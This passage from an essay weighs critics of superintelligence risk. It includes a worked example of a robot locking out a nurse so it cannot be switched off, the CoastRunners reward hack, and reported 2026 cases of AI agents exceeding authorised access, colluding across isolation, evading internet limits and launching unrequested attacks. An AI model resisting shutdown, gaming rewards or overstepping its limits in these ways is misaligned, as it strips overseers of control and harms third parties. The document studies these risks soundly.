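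Winfield asked his readers to imagine that somebody invents faster-than-light travel in the next hundred years. He would then describe all the nightmares that might follow from its misuse, until they forgot about climate change and wanted to stop the research at once. His point was that a frightening description of what would follow from an invention is not evidence that the invention is coming. (He also thought that such worries drew attention away from more urgent risks, which is a separate complaint.)

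In his later chapter, Winfield argued that the gap between narrow AI and human-level AI was about as wide as the gap between current space flight and practical faster-than-light flight. He thought it might even be wider, because physicists have candidate designs for a faster-than-light drive that are consistent with general relativity, while nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

The analogy fails in an important respect, because general intelligence already exists, while nothing has ever been seen to travel faster than light. About eight billion human brains have it, each weighing less than a kilogram and a half and running on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, so we know that ordinary matter can produce it. The best-known design for faster-than-light travel, the Alcubierre drive, needs a form of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in the necessary amounts. The missing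 theory has also turned out to matter less than Winfield and Boden supposed, because engineers made general-purpose systems without one.

Some evidence also set the hypothesis apart from faster-than-light travel. Winfield's own chapter cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point in the 2040s. He thought these experts were wrong, but physicists have no similar expectation about faster-than-light travel.

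### The energy needed to evolve an intelligent machine

Winfield aimed his energy calculation at one particular route to human-level AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that researchers might produce an AI by artificial evolution and then go further by improving the evolutionary program. In artificial evolution, a computer generates many candidate designs, tests them all, and copies the best ones with random changes, over and over. Its attraction is that nobody has to understand how intelligence works. Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, pointed out that somebody still has to pay for the electricity:

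energy = number of generations × candidates per generation × energy to simulate and test one candidate.

Evolving a simple robot's controller that has about as many artificial neurons as a roundworm has real ones might take 1,000 generations of 100 candidates each. An ordinary workstation could do this in ten hours using about 9,000 kilojoules, roughly the energy a person burns in a day.

A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections between them. In *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, Winfield (2014) estimated that simulating and testing a single candidate of that complexity could take 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). He multiplied this by a million to cover the generations, the candidates, the other species that would have to evolve alongside them and the many failed runs. He called that factor very optimistic, and it was,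 since even the simple robot needed 100,000 tests. The total was 100,000 exajoules. Humanity used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the project would take all the world's energy for about 200 years.

For comparison, Winfield tried to bound the energy used by natural evolution. His upper bound was all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, about 5.7 trillion exajoules. For the lower bound, he followed the human line back through seven stages to single-celled organisms, multiplying the energy each individual used by the size of the population and the number of generations. He arrived at about 8,000 exajoules, although the figures in his table multiply out to about 800, so he seems to have made a tenfold error. The error hardly matters because the upper bound is hundreds of millions of times larger than the lower one, and a range that wide mainly shows how little anybody can say about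 the energy evolution used.

The calculation is a good argument against evolving an AI from scratch, but it doesn't apply to the other ways of building one. Winfield listed two of these, designing an AI and reverse-engineering the brain. He also accepted that even artificial evolution would almost certainly not have to repeat natural evolution from the beginning.

Modern AI came from neural networks that learn by a method that uses far less energy than evolution. Training software calculates which way to adjust each connection in a single network to reduce the network's errors, so nobody has to breed and test a population of brains. A data centre that drew a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would use about 0.03 exajoules in a year, about a three-millionth of Winfield's total. Companies trained the language models of the early 2020s with far less energy than that. Those models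 also learn from text that people have already written, so training them doesn't require repeating the evolution that produced the writers.

A machine can beat a person even if it uses energy far less efficiently. Winfield estimated that AlphaGo, which won its match against Lee Sedol, used about 50,000 times as much energy as he did during a two-hour game.

### Lawrence on the limits of prediction

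Lawrence reviewed Bostrom's book because people were quoting it "as gospel" about his own field. He posted *Review of Superintelligence* on his blog in April 2016, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford then invited him to discuss it. Lawrence (2016) complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence. He proposed defining it as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task, adding the last few words after two readers called his first version sloppy.

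Tying intelligence to a task means that a system can be highly intelligent at one thing and hopeless at another. Lawrence compared intelligence to precision in engineering. People long ago made machine tools that could make better machine tools, which led to precision far beyond that of any human hand. He called this a technological singularity too, but it frightened nobody and ran into physical limits.

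Lawrence also doubted that one machine could outdo people in every respect, since being better at one thing may make a system worse at another. He roughly estimated that a human brain computes about ten trillion times faster than it can communicate, while a computer computes only about ten times faster than it can communicate. People therefore have to spend much of their thinking on guessing what others are thinking. Lawrence suspected that our emotional intelligence grew out of this limit on communication, and that a machine might need the same limit to develop it. He may be right, but the danger Bostrom described does not require a machine to be better at everything. A system far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion could be dangerous even if it was bad at judging people's moods.

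Lawrence's main objection was that uncertainty limits how far ahead an intelligent system can plan. Planning requires prediction, and the system can only predict with a simplified model of the world, whose errors grow as it looks further ahead until the forecast is useless. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, for example, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days, and reducing it a thousandfold extends it by only twenty. Beyond a certain point, even a huge increase in computing power adds very little foresight, so Lawrence expected that the singularity would "saturate".

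He wrote that Bostrom thinks the limit "will be a long way ahead" of the human level, and that he tended to agree. He only doubted that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggested, since computers already forecast the weather much better than people can and nobody finds that unimaginable. This is a large concession, because a limit far above human ability leaves plenty of room for a machine that people cannot control. A player in a contest also needs only to see further than the opponent. Chess programs cannot calculate most positions to the end of the game, yet no human can beat the best of them.

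The same idea led Lawrence to object to one of Bostrom's examples, in which a machine has the goal of making a million paperclips. Bostrom argued that after finishing the job, the machine could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it would keep using up resources to reduce the tiny remaining doubt. Lawrence replied that the intelligent response to uncertainty is to hold back, because acting uses energy and may achieve nothing. He thought a machine that wrecked the world over a possible miscount would be a "savant idiot" rather than a superintelligence.

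Whether the machine would hold back depends on its goal. If the goal includes saving energy, the machine will stop when the remaining doubt is small enough, but if the goal counts only paperclips, it has no reason to stop. Lawrence assumed the first case by including energy saving in his definition of intelligence. Bostrom would say that this depends on the machine's goal, which its designers would have to get right.

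Lawrence thought it was also too early to prepare in detail for dangers thirty years away. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly predicted that Americans would be the first to go to the Moon, but he sent them there with an enormous gun. Lawrence saw research as exploration, in which people set out for Asia and find America. That is a fair reason not to write detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed. But unpredictable research might also produce dangerous machines much sooner than expected, so Lawrence's argument is not a reason to assume a delay.

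### Bryson: culture is the intelligence explosion

Bryson said in the Observer in February 2015 that AI "just makes us smarter", but that as people get smarter they keep creating dangers such as climate change and nuclear weapons. The question, she said, is whether people can keep regulating themselves. She thought they were "doing pretty well" so far.

Bryson also developed her 2014 claim that the intelligence explosion is human culture, under way since the invention of writing. Bryson (2018), in *Living with AGI*, accepted the logic that a system that learns how to learn will compound what it knows and grow exponentially. She objected that people imagined this system as a future humanlike machine, when the description already fits human culture "perfectly". Bryson (2019), in *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*, counted global warming and species loss among the unintended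 results of a culture that nobody had designed with care.

Bryson's explanation of why culture is so powerful begins with how quickly possible plans multiply. An agent that can do 100 different things has 10,000 possible two-step plans and a million three-step plans. No intelligence, however large, can examine all the plans that might be worth considering. Searching in parallel helps, but twice as many processors take up twice the space and use twice the energy. People do better than other animals because billions of them search in parallel and tell one another what they find. For the same reason, she thought there was no single all-powerful algorithm to discover.

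The philosopher Neil Levy made a related argument in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*. He held that the capacity for cumulative culture is central to human success, so we have less to fear from a singularity than many people think.

Bryson (2018) presented her view at a parliamentary event that July, and Bostrom spoke straight after her. She had raised the problem of how much computation search requires, and he thought AlphaGo showed that exponential growth in AI could overcome it. Bryson replied on her blog that progress in computer Go had been linear, and steady enough for people to predict within a few months when a program would pass human level. She also noted that people designed Go to be enjoyable, and that the same methods might not work on problems nobody had designed.

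Bryson may well have been right about the graph. But she added that people had ignored this steady progress until the machine won, which is not reassuring, because slow growth can pass human level without anybody being ready.

The first of two larger difficulties with treating AI as more of the same is speed. In an early short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) argued that human brain power is probably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, because somebody has to think of every invention and theory. AI that could do the thinking would remove a limit that culture has had since it began, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the resulting changes would come much faster than human institutions are designed to handle. Societies took generations to adapt to printing and to factories. Bryson's hope that people will learn to govern themselves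 better, as they have before, depends on their having enough time to do so.

The other difficulty is how human culture has treated other species. Bryson saw no real reason to expect that AI would wipe people out, even if it competed with them, because people have not wiped out the many species, particularly microbes, on which they depend. But in her July speech she also pointed out that people now outweigh all wild land mammals combined, and that very few large mammals remain that people do not eat or play with. If culture is a superintelligence, it has spared the creatures it needed and displaced most of the others, and an AI that could run its own power stations and laboratories would not need people.

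Bryson's one checkable forecast, in her 2019 chapter, was that AI's rapid growth would "soon plateau" once machines and people shared the same boundary of knowledge. AI had grown quickly, she wrote, largely by extracting solutions that people and nature had already found. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, had already gone beyond that boundary in 2017, when it learned entirely from games against itself and became stronger than the version that beat Lee. Researchers have since used similar trial and error to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. No general plateau has appeared, though she may still be right about subjects in which nobody can check an answer automatically.

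### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of the work of improving AI. According to an article in Scientific American, computers were improving themselves in narrow domains, but the runaway systems that Irving Good described had not arrived.

Feedback does not have to run away. Suppose that an improvement worth 1 unit helps to bring about a further improvement worth *r*, which brings about another worth *r*², and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the whole series adds up to

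1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the total improvement is twice the original one, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times the original. In both cases the process dies out unless people keep adding effort of their own. It sustains itself only if *r* reaches 1. Winfield's argument for a brake is in effect a claim that *r* will stay below 1 or soon fall below it.

The developers report that their own systems are contributing rapidly more to their work. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, its post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*,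 announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

However, writing code is only one part of research. If it takes a quarter of a team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team still needs the other three quarters, so it works only a third faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among software developers, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

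Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, though they fit with what OpenAI found in its own work. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

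If AI's improvement of itself were already self-sustaining, progress should be speeding up. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That rise is fast but close to linear. Over the same period, AI companies greatly increased their spending on computers, and their own systems took over much of the programming. Steady progress despite rapidly growing effort is roughly what Winfield's brake would produce. This does not prove that the brake exists, because a point may represent different amounts of ability at the top and bottom of the index, and because most of the growth in AI's share of the research is only months old.

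Lawrence expected people and machines to develop together for a long time before any machine took over, and AI laboratories in 2026 do work that way. People choose the questions and judge the answers, while the systems do more and more of the work in between. Bryson's phrase about AI making us smarter also fits this arrangement. But people still supply the direction, and the companies are trying to change that. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

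## Can a machine that wants nothing be dangerous?

Boden expected any machine, even an AI far more capable than people, to do only what people asked of it. In 2018 she said that robots "won't want to" take over. "They don't want anything," she explained, "they do what they are designed to do." On this view, only living creatures have ambition and resentment, so a machine has no reason to turn against anyone.

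In October 2017 Winfield told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that AIs are "just engineered systems like washing machines and word processors", and that an AI can no more care about someone than a washing machine can. Lord Levene, a committee member, replied that a washing machine had caught fire in his house while the couple living there were out, and had virtually gutted it. He asked who was responsible. Winfield said responsibility should lie with the designers, manufacturers, owners and operators, as with a car.

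The fire also shows that a machine can do great damage without wanting anything. Winfield already knew this from his background in safety engineering. He made the comparison to argue that AIs on which lives depend should meet the same standards of provable safety as aircraft autopilots.

In an earlier book chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Bryson accepted that an autonomous robot has its own "internal motivational structure", but she argued that people choose what goes into it, either directly, by programming its goals, or indirectly, by deciding how it will learn: "All their goals are derived from us." By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she opposed building robots that would count as persons. She thought it might be sensible to program a robot to avoid somebody who was damaging it, but saw no reason to make it suffer as well.

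In her 2019 chapter, Bryson said the human urge to dominate others comes from our evolution as social apes. Intelligence alone does not produce it, she argued, and machines that beat people at arithmetic and chess had shown no sign of ambition. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will become power-hungry just by becoming clever, but Bostrom did not believe that either, as his orthogonality thesis makes clear.

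### The principles of robotics

Boden, Bryson and Winfield had all publicly endorsed the idea of robots as tools before the argument about superintelligence began. The five Principles of Robotics came out of the 2010 meeting held by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, and went online in 2011. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) republished them in a journal with only minor corrections. Its fourteen authors include all three critics.

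The group started from the three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for his robots: do not harm people, obey them, and protect your own existence. They objected that Asimov's laws give orders to robots as if robots were people, whereas real laws have to bind the humans who design and use them. Four of their principles bear on this:

- **Responsibility:** "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The commentary describes robots as "just tools, designed to achieve goals and desires that humans specify".
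- **Safety:** Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
- **Honesty:** Designers should not use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users, for example by selling a toy that seems to have expensive needs.
- **Ownership:** It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps from a register like the one for cars.

The safety principle replaced Asimov's law of self-protection because "robots have no selves", as Bryson (2016) put it in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers build "self-defence" into a robot.

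Bryson recalled that the research council was afraid the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics were more worried that people would mistake robots for persons, which would let companies and governments blame a machine for their own decisions. Writing rules for these purposes does not require predicting what future machines will do, and Bryson said the principles "do not seek to determine what is possible".

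Prescott (2017) objected in *Robots are not just tools* that the principles assume too easily that we know the limits of future robots. "Just tools" survives this objection as a rule about liability, because a court can hold a company responsible for a robot however clever the robot is. It is much weaker as a forecast about future robots, because making a manufacturer liable for harm gives it a good reason to prevent harm but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

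### Why having a goal may be enough

The main reply to Boden is that a machine does not need desires to be dangerous, because pursuing a goal can have the same effect. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom built on it in his claim about instrumental convergence.

1. Designers give a machine a goal, or train it until it behaves as though it had one.
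2. The machine compares possible plans and chooses the one that it predicts will achieve the goal best.
3. Whatever the goal is, the machine will usually achieve less of it if somebody switches it off halfway. It will usually achieve more with extra money, computing power or information.
4. A sufficiently capable machine will therefore tend to choose plans that keep it running and gain it resources, unless something in its goal counts against them.
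5. People may need those resources themselves, or may want to switch the machine off.

In a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, Stuart Russell said that a capable system will seek survival and resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes him in its article *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*.

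None of the five steps mentions feelings. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules and the result of each game. Nobody told it that queens were valuable, but it learned to protect its queen because this helped it win. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also used chess programs to argue that a machine can act effectively on its preferences without being conscious. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from Bostrom's institute, treats "superefficient algorithm" as another name for a superintelligence, a term that makes it easier to see that the argument does not depend on a mind like ours.

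John Searle, whose Chinese room Bishop had borrowed, rejected the argument in a review of Bostrom's book. He said that a machine's malice is a worry only if it is real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness. Bostrom's argument, however, does not depend on malice. Searle also said it was easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight. He therefore accepted that a machine without consciousness could kill people, and denied only that it would set out to do so on its own. The argument from instrumental goals is that a machine might harm people while pursuing something else its programmers had asked for.

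### An example: the robot and the night nurse

Suppose that a hospital robot sorts blood samples overnight and still has 500 to do at midnight. A nurse comes in at that hour, and on one night in five she switches it off. The robot could lock the door first, but this would take as long as sorting ten samples. Its program scores each plan by the number of samples it expects to sort:

- leave the door open: 0.8 × 500 = 400
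- lock the door: 500 − 10 = 490

The program therefore locks the door. It is not afraid of the nurse, and nobody gave it a rule about protecting itself.

The designers could deduct 100 points for locking the door, which would lower that plan's score to 390. But the robot might then turn out the light so that the nurse walks past, or push a trolley in front of the switch. The designers would have to think of every such plan in advance.

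Russell (2022) argued in *If We Succeed* that the usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective will work less and less well, because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. As a different solution, he proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people really want. In the hospital, suppose that the samples are contaminated on one night in five, so that sorting them does harm and each one sorted counts as −1. The robot cannot tell which nights these are.

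| Situation | Score if the door stays open | Score if the robot locks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal: every sample counts as +1 | 400 | 490 |
| The nurse switches the robot off only on the bad nights | 400 | 294 |
| The nurse switches it off on one night in five at random | 240 | 294 |

When the nurse knows which nights are bad, the robot does better by leaving the door open, because she will stop it from doing harm. When she switches it off at random, the robot locks her out again. Uncertainty therefore makes a machine accept correction only if it also treats the person's decision as good evidence about what it should do.

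### Boden's half-concession

Boden came close to accepting this argument when she conceded that machines might find "solutions which don't suit us". Locking out the nurse would be one such solution.

OpenAI had found a harmless example in 2016, when it trained a program to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the score as the goal. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored higher than human players usually did.

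The program did exactly what its designers had rewarded, so Boden's statement that machines "do what they are designed to do" was true of it, but the designers did not get the race they had in mind. Boden stopped short of a full concession, which would have meant adding that one of the unsuitable solutions might be to prevent people from correcting the machine.

### Bryson's reply: designers decide what a machine can do

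Bryson described the argument from instrumental goals fairly in her 2019 chapter. She wrote that even a system with carefully chosen goals might develop unexpected subgoals. Her examples were a chess robot that learns to shoot the people who switch it off at night, and a filing robot that turns the planet into paperclips. She called both "ludicrous". No one has ever built a chess program that can fire a gun or that represents any resource beyond the board, except perhaps time. Designers decide what a system can perceive and do, and she thought they should use those decisions to make it safe.

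This is the best of the critics' answers, and it works for the hospital robot. If the robot's software represents only samples and trays, it cannot consider a plan to lock the door. The argument from instrumental goals therefore also requires that the machine can represent a threat to its goal and respond to it. The designers of a narrow AI can usually make sure that it does not meet this condition.

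This is much harder to do with language models, because their training text includes material on computer security and on how people switch machines off. Companies then connect the models to computers and the internet to make them more useful. Designers can still restrict a model's access, but each restriction makes it less useful, and customers are paying for its usefulness.

Training also makes it harder to know what goal a machine has. A programmer can read a goal that was written into a program, but a company that trains a neural network knows what behaviour it rewarded and cannot simply look inside the network to see what goal, if any, resulted. Bryson could still say that the goal derives from people, and she would be right about who is responsible, but those people may not know what the goal is.

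Winfield saw this problem and told the Lords committee that it should always be possible to find out why an AI made a decision, so people should not use systems, such as deep learning, that fail this test. His washing machine was an example of the kind of engineering he wanted, but most of the leading AI systems since then have used deep learning.

### What is left of the disagreement?

Separating wanting from pursuing a goal removes much of the disagreement. Bostrom and the critics could agree that a machine need not feel anything and that the people who build it are responsible for what it does. Bryson told a reader of her blog in 2016 that she had never questioned the logic of Bostrom's argument about superintelligence. But she thought he misapplied it if he expected the problem to begin only with some "mystical new technology", because governments and corporations already posed it. Russell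 and Tegmark, who had signed Hawking's article, cited the principles of robotics in a 2015 paper on research priorities for AI.

They still disagreed about whether ordinary engineering is enough. Bryson argued that AI safety is not a new field, since systems engineering is older than computers and programmers have long used it to make AI safe. In the Observer in 2015, Bryson said that people can build safe systems but "sometimes make mistakes", and that nobody can guarantee that they won't.

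Engineers learn from mistakes. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause, and airlines can ground other aircraft of the same type until the manufacturer fixes the fault. Bostrom worried that this would not work with a superintelligence that had reason to resist correction, because people might not get a second attempt. If he is right, a good record with earlier machines is not enough. But if designers can always keep a machine correctable, as Bryson's approach assumes, superintelligence becomes a difficult engineering problem like earlier ones.

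### The AI agents of 2026

By 2026 companies were running AI agents, models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer. Several agents acted outside their instructions. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

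Other cases came to light over the next two months:

- Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).
- An agent in an OpenAI training run evaded limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
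- OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

These cases count against Boden's inference that because machines have no desires of their own, they will not do what people don't want. The agents broke into computers they had no permission to enter, whether or not they wanted anything. METR concluded that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked. That information is useful to a system trying to score well, so the attack fits the prediction that machines will seek resources that help them with their task. It is not evidence that the agents were trying to keep themselves running.

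Bryson and Winfield could reasonably point out that people had trained these systems to hack and then failed to contain them. Anthropic's tests went wrong partly because people had misconfigured them. In each case there is a company to hold responsible, as the principles of robotics require, and better engineering might have prevented the harm.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested for this behaviour in a simulation, giving an early version of GPT-6 Astra a task with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may have tried just as often and failed more, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Astra was more inclined to attack.

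None of this shows that superintelligence is near or that people could not control it. The agents were skilled at hacking but not superintelligent, and OpenAI contained them. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI took until 20 July to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

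## What did the critics fear instead, and did talk of superintelligence distract from it?

Noel Sharkey, Nigel Shadbolt and Alan Bundy thought AI could do serious harm without becoming as intelligent as a person. They feared that people would leave decisions, including whom to kill, to limited machines that were unfit to make them. Some of the critics also thought that talk of superintelligence made matters worse by distracting people from these dangers.

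### Sharkey's case against autonomous weapons

Sharkey objected to autonomous weapons because he thought they were not intelligent enough for the job. In 2009 Times Higher Education reported his complaint that "the military have a strange view of AI based on science fiction". He said that machines were getting better at recognising speech and faces, but that nobody should mistake this for true intelligence.

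The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In a 2012 article for the International Review of the Red Cross, Sharkey argued that robots could meet neither requirement. A sensor may detect a person, but programmers have no usable definition of a civilian to give the robot, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers can use common sense to recognise that men with rifles are wedding guests firing into the air, or that a fighter is trying to surrender. A robot would face Boden's problem of relevance in these situations, and its mistakes could kill people.

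Even a very accurate machine can make many of these mistakes. Suppose a weapon watches 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are fighters, and classifies 99% of each group correctly. It will pick out 99 of the fighters and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half of its targets will be civilians. At 99.9% accuracy, it would still pick out about ten civilians.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for those deaths. The BBC's *Intelligent Machines* raised the question about the SGR-1, a sentry robot on South Korea's border that can identify possible targets more than two miles away. A person has to approve each shot, but in theory the robot could fire without approval.

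Sharkey's point about distinguishing civilians could go out of date, because computer vision has improved a great deal since 2012 and a future machine might do this better than a frightened soldier does. His point about responsibility would still hold, because a court cannot punish a machine, however accurate its vision is.

### Sharkey on care robots, biased software and extinction

Sharkey's concerns went beyond weapons. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's biographical note *Noel Sharkey* lists child care, elder care, policing, border control and bias in algorithms among his concerns since 2006. In 2010 he and his Sheffield colleague Amanda Sharkey warned that children left mostly in the care of robots might fail to form normal attachments to people. He later became co-director of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which tries to get designers and governments to consider such effects before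 robots go on sale.

In each case he worried about a machine doing a job that needs human understanding. The robot nanny does not understand what a child needs, nor does the armed robot understand what a civilian is. Parents and generals may not notice this, because both machines look competent most of the time.

Sharkey was sceptical of superintelligence itself before Hawking's warnings and dismissive of it long after them. He told New Scientist in 2009 that sentience "could be a physical system that cannot be recreated by a computer". A blogger quoted the remark in *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2009) and replied that it needed some evidence, although Sharkey had claimed only that it was possible.

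In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Sharkey said that AI poses many dangers but that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He blamed most of the risks on "the Natural stupidity of believing the hype", much as Shadbolt had in 2015. His examples were systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that researchers had shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced. Sharkey's two statements date from before 2014 and after 2021, so they are only indirect evidence of what he thought in between.

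Sharkey added that people who search for dangers that have not arrived, and may never arrive, neglect more basic problems. But fully autonomous weapons were still mostly a prospect when he began to campaign against them in 2007, and he was right not to wait. He could answer that armies already had armed drones and sentry guns, which were only a small step from full autonomy, whereas nobody knew how to build a superintelligence. That is a reason to put the nearer danger first, but it does not show that the more distant one deserves no attention.

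### Where the weapons talks stand at the end of 2026

Sharkey also co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Their review conference in December 2021 ended without progress after eight years of talks. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked movement towards binding rules.

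Support for a treaty grew after that. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from a draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. The governments' experts agreed on a set of elements for an international instrument on 4 September 2026. They did so "without prejudging its nature", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026), so it remained open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

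The next review conference ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of experts will report in 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Russia had blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats also named the United Kingdom among the countries that resisted binding rules.

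Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026, and only a month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

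Nineteen years after Sharkey began campaigning, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners say armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

### Shadbolt and Bundy on machines that are too dumb

Shadbolt warned in 2015 about "dumb-smart programs", which he said could become an existential risk if people used drones at scale. The phrase suits a program that does one thing very well and has no grasp of anything else, like the slivers of smart behaviour he had described in the Guardian.

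Scale matters because relying on people normally limits it. If every drone needs a pilot, an army that wants to fly 100,000 drones at once needs 100,000 pilots, and some of them may refuse an order to attack civilians. If the drones choose their own targets, a few people can launch them all, and a fault in the program affects every drone at the same time.

That would be enough for a massacre but not, on its own, for an existential catastrophe. Drones might lead to one by starting a nuclear war or keeping a dictatorship in power indefinitely. Both possibilities need further argument, and their probabilities are no easier to estimate than those of the steps in Bostrom's argument.

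In a February 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, Bundy argued that people expect too much of narrow AI. When a program beats every human at Go, they assume that it must be clever in other ways too, as a human champion probably would be. They may then rely on such programs for work the programs cannot do. He thought that worrying about machines being too smart distracts people from this danger.

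One example comes from long before modern AI. In October 1960, an early-warning radar in Greenland mistook the Moon rising over Norway for a large Soviet missile attack. American and Canadian officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The radar system had no information about the Moon or Khrushchev's whereabouts. The officers' doubt prevented a disaster, and Bundy feared that people would stop doubting such systems.

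Bundy's argument about excessive trust applies to dumb machines and also to very capable AI, including the kind he did not expect to see soon. People check a system that is wrong once in every ten decisions, but they soon stop checking one that is wrong once in 10,000. As a machine improves, people trust it more and are less prepared when it fails.

Sharkey, Shadbolt, Bundy and Bishop all accepted that AI could do grave harm. Bishop saw "extremely serious dangers – perhaps existential" in autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Don't rage against the machine*. The four rejected only the scenario in which a machine becomes far more intelligent than people and escapes their control. Someone who read only the headlines about Hawking being wrong could easily have missed this distinction.

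### The distraction argument

The claim that talk of superintelligence is a distraction means that attention or money would have gone to more urgent problems if people had talked about superintelligence less.

Winfield wrote in 2014 that people who worried about the singularity were "taking our eyes off other risks", by which he meant climate change and bioterrorism. Bundy and Sharkey later argued that such worries distracted from the risks of existing AI, and by 2023 this argument was common. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the Science Media Centre that talk of superintelligent AI was serving big technology companies as "a distraction technique".

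Bryson also wrote on the subject that year. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists her among writers who suggested that people raise the fear of AI on purpose to distract from the real issues. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who works mainly on the safety side and calls such suggestions conspiracy theories, so this is an opponent's summary. Whether anyone meant to distract people is also a separate question from whether they did, since a company might try and fail, and a sincere scientist might do it by accident.

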